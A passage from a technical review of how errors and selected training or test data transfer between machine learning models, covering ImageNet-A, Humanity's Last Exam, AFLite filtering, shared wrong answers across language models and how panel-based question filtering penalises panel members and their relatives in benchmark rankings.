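| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| The 8B model's pairs, then both | 92.1% | 91.8% |

These results show only that training on pairs from another model was better than training on no pairs. Liu, Liu and colleagues did not train a version on the 4B model's own mistakes or on randomly chosen wrong actions. The tests had 140 familiar and 134 unfamiliar tasks, so the four gains amount to five, ten, one and four tasks. They also did not report how much the 4B results varied between runs.

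The 4B model also received three more passes of training when it used the pairs. Extra imitation training did not improve the 8B model's ALFWorld scores, so the additional passes alone probably don't explain the 4B model's gain. The 8B model gained about four points over imitation on both sets of tasks when it used its own pairs, which is similar to or less than what the 4B model gained with pairs from another model. But a smaller model may have more room to improve.

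This kind of preference data may be easier to reuse than most, because the acquisition model supplies only the mistaken action in each pair. The expert's action is the same whichever model makes the mistake, and both models make their mistakes in the same simulated kitchen. Pairs could depend more on the acquisition model if it wrote both responses.

### Examples generated for one model's weaknesses

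In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a small model's uncertainty to choose which questions a larger model should base new training data on. In each round, the small model answered a set of existing questions. The researchers picked the 1,000 questions whose answers the small model had given the lowest average probability per word, and usually had GPT-4o write a new question and answer based on each one. They then retrained the small model from its starting point on all the data generated so far.

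In each of four experiments, random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the score of the best selection method. Information about the model being trained seemed to matter. When questions were instead chosen using a separate reward model, scoring the small model's own answers worked better than scoring the reference answers, which would be the same for every model.

This makes the data a good candidate for a transfer test, but each experiment had only one small model, and no other model trained on its data. The generation step could weaken any dependence on the small model. Question sets that were harder for that model led to harder generated sets, but the difficulty of an individual question was only weakly related to the difficulty of the one generated from it. GPT-4o would pass on the general kind of difficulty but lose much of what made a particular question hard for the small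 model.

### Changes of size and changes of family

The table lists experiments in which data selected with one model was used to train another, grouped by what changed between the two models. Only Bae and colleagues' comparison and the GrADS experiments include both a random or unfiltered baseline and a baseline trained on data selected entirely with the model being trained.

| Method | Model change | Against random data | Against native data |
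|---|---|---|---|
| **Same family** | | | |
| GrADS | Qwen1.5, 1.8B to 7B and 14B | Better | Slightly worse |
| Pass-rate filter | Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | Better than unfiltered | Better |
| Pairs of actions | Qwen3, 8B to 4B | Not tested, better than no pairs | Not tested |
| Mixture-then-Select | Qwen3-8B to Qwen2-72B | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Different family** | | | |
| GrADS | Qwen1.5-1.8B to ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B | Better | About equal |
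| Mixture-then-Select | Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Better than stratified | Not tested |
| Mixture-then-Select | Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | No better than stratified | Worse than partly native |

Changing only the model's size did little harm in the experiments that had a proper comparison, which agrees with the earlier finding that BERT could learn from data selected with its distilled version. Results for changing the model family are mixed, and most of those experiments also changed the size. Transfer succeeded in the test on Llama-3.1-8B, the only one that changed the family while keeping the size nearly the same.

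None of these comparisons is an upgrade from one generation of a model to the next. The change from Qwen3-8B to Qwen2-72B was to an older model. The closest evidence concerns a training signal instead of selected examples. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) took the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement learning and used it to train another model. A signal from Qwen2.5 raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 24.6 points in mathematics and 9.1 in code, but a signal from Qwen3 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 6.4 in code. The distance between the two models did not predict whether the transfer would work.

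## Test items kept because a model failed, and how later models score on them

Teams also often make a test harder by running one or more models on candidate items and keeping those the models get wrong. The test stays hard as long as later models make the same errors, so their scores show how error transfer changes over time. Two well-documented cases are ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that one type of network misclassified, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains academic questions that several leading language models failed.

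### Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 (2015) is a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that this network got wrong. They used 200 of the classes, mostly ones that a person would rarely confuse, and selected the photographs in four steps:

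1. They downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had added.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat and lynx.
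4. They picked out clear photographs by hand, each showing only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, from which they chose 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. The table shows how some of them scored on ImageNet-A after training only on the standard 1,000-class training set.

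| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | 1.8% |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 2.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | Convolutional | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, larger version | Convolutional | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | Convolutional | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | Convolutional | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | Transformer | 19.1% |
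| DeiT-base | Transformer | 28.2% |

Networks with different designs repeated nearly all of ResNet-50's errors. Neither AlexNet, which is three years older than ResNet-50, nor DenseNet-121, which connects its layers differently, did better than a new copy of ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the errors to tendencies that these networks share, such as relying on colour, texture and background. For example, networks associate snow with shovels and wood with nails because each pair often appears together in training photographs.

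Part of the drop may come from the change of source, because photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr differ from those in ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare ImageNet-A with an unfiltered sample of their downloads. However, 89% of the dragonfly photographs had at least one crop that met the condition for deletion, which suggests that the filter mattered more than the change of source.

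### Transformers and image-text models

DeiT, the transformer in the table, uses no convolutions but still misclassified at least 72% of the photographs, compared with about 10% for people. DeiT-small scored 4.5 points higher than Res2Net-50, which has about as many parameters. But DeiT's training included Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and Mixup alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.4 points. The move from convolutions to a transformer may therefore have removed few of the errors. The change from ResNet-50 to Res2Net-50 removed more (12.4 points) although both are convolutional, so how different two architectures seem is evidently a poor guide to how many errors they share.

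More training data sometimes helped too. ResNet-50 scored 11.4% when Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained it on about 14 million labelled photographs, roughly ten times the usual number, but only 1.6% when they pretrained it on a large set of scenes.

Much larger gains came with image-text models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with the text that accompanied them, and classifies a photograph by finding the class name that fits best. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two methods of protecting CLIP against altered pixels lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 50 and 45 points, so the original must have scored at least about 50%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a protected version of CLIP scored 34.2%, below the ordinary version. It also found that SigLIP2, a newer image-text model, was more robust than CLIP on nearly all of the paper's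 tests.

CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in its training data and training task, and often in its architecture, so these scores do not isolate which change mattered most. Within a few years, though, a leading model could correctly classify about half of the photographs or more. Protection against altered pixels did not help and also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, which supports treating altered images and naturally difficult ones as separate problems.

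The errors on ImageNet-A transferred to almost every network of the time, but training on its photographs did not help even the type of network used to select them. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest, where it scored below 2%, no better than before. One reason may be that the training set had only about 30 photographs per class.

### Questions that several language models failed

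Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but screened each question with several models at once. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions on more than 100 subjects, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer.

Before experts could submit a question, they had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also had to test questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. They could submit a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

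Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screen. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions and selected the best. The first public version had 3,000 questions, the number given in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The current version has 2,500, after a check for faulty questions and ones a web search could answer. Phan and colleagues also keep a private set.

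The launch scores below are for the questions without images, which all eight models could attempt. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Helped to screen the questions | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | 4.6% |
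| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Yes | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | Yes | 13.4% |

Models that took no part in the screening averaged 7.9%, compared with 4.8% for those that did. Most of this gap comes from the first group having more reasoning models. Among the non-reasoning models, Grok 2 did no better than the three that had screened the questions. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 led o1 by only 0.7 points, about the size of the sampling error.

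Only o3-mini scored clearly higher than o1. Its lead was large in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), but the two were about level in most other subjects, and o1 was ahead in the humanities. If o1 had scored low mainly because it helped to screen the questions, o3-mini's lead should have been more even across subjects. A simpler explanation is that o3-mini is strong in mathematics and physics. However, o3-mini could also be weaker than o1 in the other subjects, with its scores there helped by not having been used to screen the questions.

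The new models therefore shared at least 86% of the failures. This is partly because four to six models had to fail a question before it entered the set. That requirement removes questions that are hard only because of one model's quirks and keeps those that are hard for most models of the time.

Later models score higher on these questions. *ReThinker* (February 2026) reports a score of about 25.4% for Grok-4, compared with about 3% for Grok 2 at launch. Grok-4 came out in July 2025 and is now well behind the leading models, so the best scores at the end of 2026 are probably much higher. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

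### Why a screened model can score above zero

GPT-4o, o1 and the other screening models had failed almost every question during screening, but they scored between 2% and 8% when tested again. A model's answers vary between attempts, and a screen based on one attempt removes only the questions the model happened to get right that time.

Suppose that a model tries 1,000 questions. It always solves 300 of them, never solves 600, and solves the other 100 half the time. The screen removes the 300 easy questions and about 50 of the uncertain ones. Of the 650 left, the model will solve about 25 on a second attempt, a score of 3.8%, without having improved at all. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a question, its expected score on the questions kept is

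Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where both sums run over all the questions it tried. The score is zero only if every question is one that the model always solves or never solves.

The multiple-choice rule adds to this, because one of the screening models may have answered correctly the first time. But on a second attempt, the models scored lower than random guessing would suggest. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so guessing among five options on those questions alone would give an overall score of 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8%. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the whole exam, including the short-answer questions. Some questions have more than five options, which lowers the expected score from guessing, but the model probably kept choosing particular wrong options.

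A stricter screen would remove more of the uncertain questions. ImageNet-A kept a photograph only if two networks misclassified it on ten crops each and neither gave the right class more than a 15% probability. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.2% on these photographs, compared with at least 90% on ordinary ones. In the reading-comprehension experiments, where the adversary had to fail a question only once, retrained copies scored a fifth to a quarter as high as they did on ordinary questions. Phan and colleagues chose to keep the uncertain questions, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

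### Whether people still do better

A low score does not show whether a test item exposes a weakness of models or is simply hard or badly written. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore that also uses people's answers. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

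P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. If β is one unit above θ, the probability of a correct answer is 88% when γ is 2, but only 55% when γ is 0.2. An ambiguous question tends to have a low γ because skill is little help in answering it.

After estimating these values from many answers, Sung and colleagues calculate

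AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

where

- μ is the probability of a correct answer for people of above-average skill, minus the same probability for models of above-average skill
- κ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with γ, so that questions which separate skill levels well count for more
- δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chance of answering correctly, which lowers the score of doubtful questions.

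A positive score means that people do better than models. Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four question sets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024:

| Question set | μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, trivia written in 2023 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, older trivia | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2, true-or-false claims | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
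| Bamboogle, two-step questions | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

They also recalculated the scores year by year as new models came out. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, which means the better models now outperform the better people on them. AdvQA's score fell least.

Sung and colleagues created AdvQA, a set of questions that trivia experts wrote with feedback from small models, including DistilBERT and T5. Some of the questions still fooled GPT-4, so errors transferred from small models to a much larger one, as they had between image networks. One question asked for the president of the country represented by the second letter in BRICS. People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia".

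AdvQA's slower decline does not establish that its questions will stay hard for models longer. It is newer than TrickMe and FM2, so models had less time to improve on it. Editing and expert comments also cut it from 399 questions to 182. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowdworkers answered AdvQA, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle, so a negative score can reflect less expert people as well as better models. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so AdvQA's positive score may not hold for current ones.

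### How often models choose the same wrong answer

A test built from a model's failures must become easier if later models improve enough on the original pool of items. If model A fails 200 of 1,000 questions and its successor fails 50, the successor will score 75% on a test made from A's failures even if A also failed all 50. Shared errors can make this happen more slowly but cannot prevent it. Adversarial NLI has similarly become easier, with later models scoring well above the original adversaries but still far from perfectly.

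The largest measurements of how similar errors are come from Kim and colleagues, who calculated how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. If models picked at random among the wrong options, the agreement on a question with k options would be 1/(k − 1). They applied the measure to two public leaderboards:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
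| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Average agreement | 60.0% | 42.3% |
| Pairs above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Other averages in the same paper allow a rough estimate of how often one model fails the questions that another failed. On Helm, a typical pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to 69% of all questions. On the questions that at least one of them missed, they gave the same wrong answer 24% of the time. Together with the 60%, these averages imply that each model failed about 29% of all questions but about 57% of those the other had failed, so a test made from one model's failures would have roughly doubled the other's failure rate.

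Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of provider, architecture and accuracy on agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement between two models was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they shared an architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and the paper gives no figure for architecture because many of the models there are proprietary. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where expected agreement rose by 13.6 points, to about 74%, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same difference added about 5 points on Hugging Face.

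The regression explained 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face, so much of the similarity has other causes. Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A team that screens test items with models from two companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

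Models that tend to choose the same wrong answer can still fail different questions. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The best model failed 9.5% of the questions, so about five sixths of its failures were questions that at least one other model got right. A test made from those failures would be hard for many of the other models, but it would contain few questions that none of them could answer.

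### What wrong answer keys contribute

Some correct answers are marked wrong because the recorded answer is wrong. Two models that both answer such a question correctly are then counted as making the same error. Kim and colleagues treated the recorded answers as correct, so their agreement rates include any such cases.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let w be the share of jointly failed questions with a wrong key, and suppose that models always agree on those. If they agree on a share g of the others, the observed agreement is

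w + (1 − w)g

Wrong keys could explain all of the agreement above chance on Helm only if g were 1/3 and w were 40%. A typical pair jointly failed about 16% of the questions, so roughly 6.5% of the exam's keys would have to be wrong. That share is high but not impossible, so wrong keys could account for a substantial part of the agreement, though probably not all of it.

Wrong answer keys could also help to explain why more accurate models agree more. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but the wrong keys remain. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong, those questions make up a fifth of two models' shared failures when the models fail 15% of the test in common, and three fifths when they fail 5% in common. Kim and colleagues suggest another possible reason: some wrong options are closer to the truth, and better models may be more likely to choose them.

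Wrong answer keys are a less likely explanation for the Colombian law results. A wrong key should make most competent models fail the question, but all 15 models failed only 1.6% of the questions, so most of the agreement probably came from attractive wrong options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with more than 12,000 questions and up to ten options for each. All 37 failed 160 of the questions. If they had answered those at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. The keys most need checking on questions where all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, while questions with scattered answers are more likely to be hard.

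Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the screening models fail all 30 and 16% of the rest. The screen then keeps those 30 and about 155 questions with correct keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 16%. Review can remove some of the questions with wrong keys, but the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

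Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The second figure would have been 25% if one expert's disagreement had been enough to reject an answer. Some disputed answers may be right, since some reviewers did not know of the paper or concept that supported them. But if all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and disputed answers could account for up to three quarters of the failures of a model that scored 80%.

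## How filtering by model answers changes scores and rankings

Because models share many errors, a test filtered using some models' answers is harder for most other models too. It may be even harder for the models used in the filtering, in which case a ranking would understate their ability. Researchers have measured this extra difficulty for filters that use one model and filters that use several.

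### One model as the filter

AFLite, the filtering algorithm that Le Bras and colleagues studied, removes the examples whose labels simple classifiers can most often predict from one model's representations. To turn the inference dataset SNLI into a harder benchmark, they trained 64 linear classifiers in each round, each on 50,000 random examples. An example's predictability score is the fraction of the classifiers' predictions for it that were correct, so 51 correct predictions out of 60 give a score of 0.85. After scoring the examples, they removed the 10,000 with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75, and they stopped once fewer than 10,000 examples scored that high.

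Filtering with RoBERTa as the adversary left 92,000 examples, about half as many as their milder filtering of the same dataset. They also ran the filter with BERT and with ESIM, an older recurrent network. The table shows the accuracy of models trained and tested on each version of the dataset.

| | All of SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
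| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Every filter made the test harder for every model, and even filtering with ESIM, the weakest adversary, lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points. The smaller training set explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 examples. Human accuracy also fell by up to ten points, so filtering removed some examples that were legitimately easy.

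RoBERTa scored highest, BERT second and ESIM third on every version of the dataset, but the gaps between them changed. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full dataset, 4.2 points after filtering with ESIM, 9.6 after filtering with BERT and 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. BERT's lead over ESIM was largest, at 13.2 points, after filtering with ESIM. ESIM and BERT therefore each trailed the next-best model by the most on data filtered with its own answers.

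A general drop in scores does not rule out an extra penalty for relatives of the model used for filtering. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models describe time series, has a hard subset of 7,000 questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni answered wrongly. Five other models scored 5 to 29 points lower on this subset than on 600 questions that Qwen had answered correctly. The paper concludes that the questions are "broadly harder, not uniquely harder for Qwen". The scores support "broadly harder", but the comparison included no other Qwen model, so it could not reveal an extra penalty for Qwen's relatives.

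### Eighteen filters for the same test sets

Phang and colleagues tested the effect on rankings directly. They used 18 pretrained models, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both as adversaries and as the models under test. They took the data from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and two multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

They changed AFLite to filter only the test examples. In each round, they trained the simple classifiers on training examples, then removed every test example with a predictability score of at least 0.75. The 18 tested models still learned from the full training sets, so any change in their scores came only from removing test examples.

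Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model. Guessing would score 33%. Most models stayed well above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, perhaps because those datasets were already harder and the simple classifiers could predict fewer of the answers.

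The rankings depended on the adversary, the model used for filtering. On the two multiple-choice sets, models that scored higher on the full test still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries changed the order much more.

Much of this reordering could be noise. With strong filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so adjacent models in the ranking were only about 0.6 points apart on average. A score near 40% on a 2,000-item test has a standard error of 1.1 points, which is enough to change the order of many of the models.

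Nearly every model fell in the ranking when the test was filtered with its own pretrained base. Most fell several places, and none rose. Noise does not explain this, because a random reshuffle would lower the top models but would raise those in the lower half about as often as it lowered them. Filtering also lowered the score of the adversary, the model used to filter, more than other models' scores on average. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the models under test separately from the copies they used for filtering, so the penalty applies to the pretrained model rather than to one trained copy of it.

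Adversarial NLI and the reading-comprehension questions of Bartolo and colleagues, which people wrote to fool a model, showed signs of the same penalty. Phang and colleagues considered that evidence inconclusive because only two of the 18 models were among the adversaries for those datasets.

Filtering also changed the quality of the labels. Each SNLI and MNLI test example has labels from five people, at least three of whom agree. The table shows the average share of the five who chose the majority label.

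| Adversary | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Weakest model (MiniBERTa) | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT, large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3, large | 73.2% | 73.2% |

On the full MNLI test, an average of 0.6 of the five annotators per example disagreed with the majority label, compared with 1.3 after filtering with the strongest model. The examples AFLite removed in its first round had around 90% agreement, whichever model it used. Rankings on the filtered test therefore depend heavily on examples whose labels people dispute, and some of those labels may be wrong.

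Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several varied models might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would not fix the labels, because every adversary selected disproportionately many disputed examples. For disputed examples, they suggest collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of people's answers. They also advise against using the adversary's own score to measure the test's difficulty.

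### Why a panel member's own vote cannot help it

Many current benchmarks filter questions with a panel of models. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, used one of the strictest rules. It showed each question to four models in turn and dropped the question as soon as one model answered correctly, which left 3,466 of the initial 68,214 questions. *ARCH-B* (2026), another test for models that handle images, used a looser rule and sent a question on to human review if at most two of four models answered it correctly.

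*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that, under threshold rules like these, a panel member's own vote cannot raise its score on the remaining items. The proof requires that the same answers be used for voting and scoring.

Suppose that a panel has four members, A, B, C and D, and keeps an item if fewer than half of them solve it, which means at most one. The effect of A's answer depends on how many of the other three solved the item:

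| Solved by B, C and D | If A fails | If A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Item stays | Item stays |
| One | Item stays | Item goes |
| Two or three | Item goes | Item goes |

A's answer affects whether an item stays in the test only when exactly one other member solved it. In that case, the item stays only if A fails it.

Now suppose that an outside model U replaces A in the filtering group. Among the items that one other member solved, the test loses those that A fails and U solves, and gains those that A solves and U fails. The rest of the test stays the same. Both changes raise A's score.

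Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

- None of B, C and D solved 400 items, and A solved 100 of these.
- Exactly one of them solved 200 items. A failed 120 of these, of which U solved 50. A solved the other 80, of which U failed 30.
- Two or three of them solved the remaining 400 items, which leave the test in any case.

With A on the panel, the test has 400 + 120 = 520 items and A solves 100 of them, a score of 19.2%. With U on the panel, it has 520 − 50 + 30 = 500 items and A solves 130, a score of 26.0%. In general, the difference is

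score with U − score with A = (e·s + l·(1 − s)) / n

where

- n is the number of items in the test when A votes
- e is the number that stay only when A votes
- l is the number that stay only when U votes
- s is A's score on the test when U votes.

In the example, the difference is (50 × 0.26 + 30 × 0.74) / 520 = 6.8 percentage points. It can't be negative for any panel, threshold or set of items, because none of the terms can be negative. It is zero if A and U agree on every item that depends on the vote.

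The counts in *ARCH-B* suggest that many items can depend on a single model's answer when the panel is small. Of the 1,013 questions that went to human review, 610 had exactly two correct answers from the four models. Each would have dropped out if either of the other two models had also answered correctly. On average, each model's failure was decisive for 305 questions, or 30%.

### How the penalty changes with panel size

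Li measured the penalty with stored answers from many models, drawing 100 random panels of each size. The answers came from BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 programming tasks, and MMLU, an exam with four-option questions on 57 subjects. He scored each panel member twice, once after an outside model replaced it on the panel and once after the same outside model replaced a different member, and compared the two scores. The second replacement is a control, because any new member can make the test easier or harder.

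With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.07 percentage points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. The loss was only 0.39 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.03 with 64 on MMLU, as each vote decides fewer items on a larger panel.

On BigCodeBench, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to panel size. The penalty multiplied by the number of models stayed between 32 and 38, so a panel of four would lower each member's score by 8 to 9 points. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly as the panel grew, since the same product rose from 39 with four models to 66 with 64 models.

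Adding models to the panel did less to reduce the effect of a member's relatives, the other panel members from the same line of models. Li also replaced a member and its relatives together. The relatives' votes added 0.09 to 0.25 points to the penalty on BigCodeBench and 0.25 to 1.26 points on MMLU. This part of the penalty did not shrink the way the member's own part did, because larger random panels contained more relatives.

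### Answers and models that never voted

The proof covers only the answers used in the vote, but a benchmark's users usually run the models again, perhaps with a different prompt. BigCodeBench has two prompt formats, a detailed description of the program and a shorter instruction. Li had panels of eight models vote with their answers to the detailed format, then scored their answers to the short one. Panel members lost 1.24 points on the short format, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. Across all the panel sizes he tested, and whichever format was used for the vote, 31% to 34% of the penalty carried over to the other format.

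About a third of the penalty therefore reflects tasks that are hard for the model in either format, and the rest depends on the format or on luck in one attempt. If the model answered again in the same format, more than a third of the penalty would probably remain, but this could not be tested because the stored data had only one answer per model and format.

Li tested whether a panel also penalises models that never voted by comparing two kinds of eight-model panel on BigCodeBench. The first had four members from the same line. The second kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from lines not yet on the panel. He then scored models that had voted on neither panel but came from the same line as the original four.

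These models scored 0.66 points lower on the concentrated panel's test than on the other (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), after subtracting the change for similarly able models from unaffected lines. The loss was 0.33 to 1.0 points for six of the seven lines and was not statistically clear for the seventh, Mistral's. The votes and scores again came from different prompt formats. If the penalty for relatives behaves like the penalty for panel members, it would be larger when the formats match.

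Neighbouring models on leaderboards are often less than 0.66 points apart, so a loss of that size can reorder them, though not models that are far apart. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined how much the order of closely scored models depends on the choice of items. They looked for items that favour some model families over others of equal ability, and kept the half of each benchmark where this effect was smallest. They split the models by owner, used models from one half of the owners to choose the items, and ranked the other half's models, so no model was scored on items chosen using its own answers.

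The overall rankings barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. The table shows how often two models from different families swapped order when their original scores were within one point of each other. The last column gives the typical rate for random subsets of the same length and similar content and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reversed, items with small family effects | Reversed, random items |
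|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, near-tied models from different families switched order about half the time when the items changed. Family differences don't explain all of this, because near-tied models from the same family also switched order about ten percentage points more often than with random items on the first four benchmarks. WinoGrande, whose creators used AFLite, showed no excess reversals. The study selected items by family effects instead of by failures, so it shows how fragile close rankings are, but not that a panel caused any of the reversals. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

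### The MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version of MMLU. To build it, Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the original questions and removed 5,886 as too easy because more than four models answered them correctly. Four of the eight were Llama-2 models (7B and 13B, each with its chat version), and the others were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat. Wang and colleagues then added questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts remove faulty questions and options.

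The panel's votes are not available, so Li studied the 6,580 original MMLU questions whose text still appears in MMLU-Pro. He used five of the eight panel models' stored answers to the four-option versions. Compared with outside models of similar overall accuracy, the five lost an average of 1.68 extra points on the surviving questions (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). The extra loss was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13B, 2.02 for Llama-2-7B, and about one point each for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Yi-6B did about one point better than expected. Without Llama-2-13B, the average loss would be under 0.8 points.

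A similar calculation for six panel models on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, gave a penalty of 1.57 points. As a check, Li tried groups of outside models, and 14% of those groups had a penalty at least as large, so the result was not unusual.

He next looked for reversals, pairs of models whose order on the surviving questions was the opposite of their order on all questions. He counted a reversal only if the score difference was statistically significant on both sets of questions after correcting for the number of pairs. He found none among the five panel models and 70 models not derived from the panel. After he added 79 models derived from the panel, he found 36 reversals among 11,781 pairs. In all 36, the model that fell behind on the surviving questions was derived from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

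This pattern would be expected if a panel dominated by Llama-2 had kept questions that related models often get wrong. But many of the models were close to guessing on these questions. Of the 70 outside models, 31 scored below 40% on the full set. These 31 scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their ranking there is weak evidence of their ability. A model that guesses may also favour one answer letter, so its score can depend on how often that letter is correct.

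Li therefore compared the questions that survived filtering with random subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and correct answer letter. The table counts all pairs of models that changed order, including those where the change was not statistically significant.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Changed order | In matched random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside models | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
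| Two outside models, both at 30% or more on the surviving questions | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
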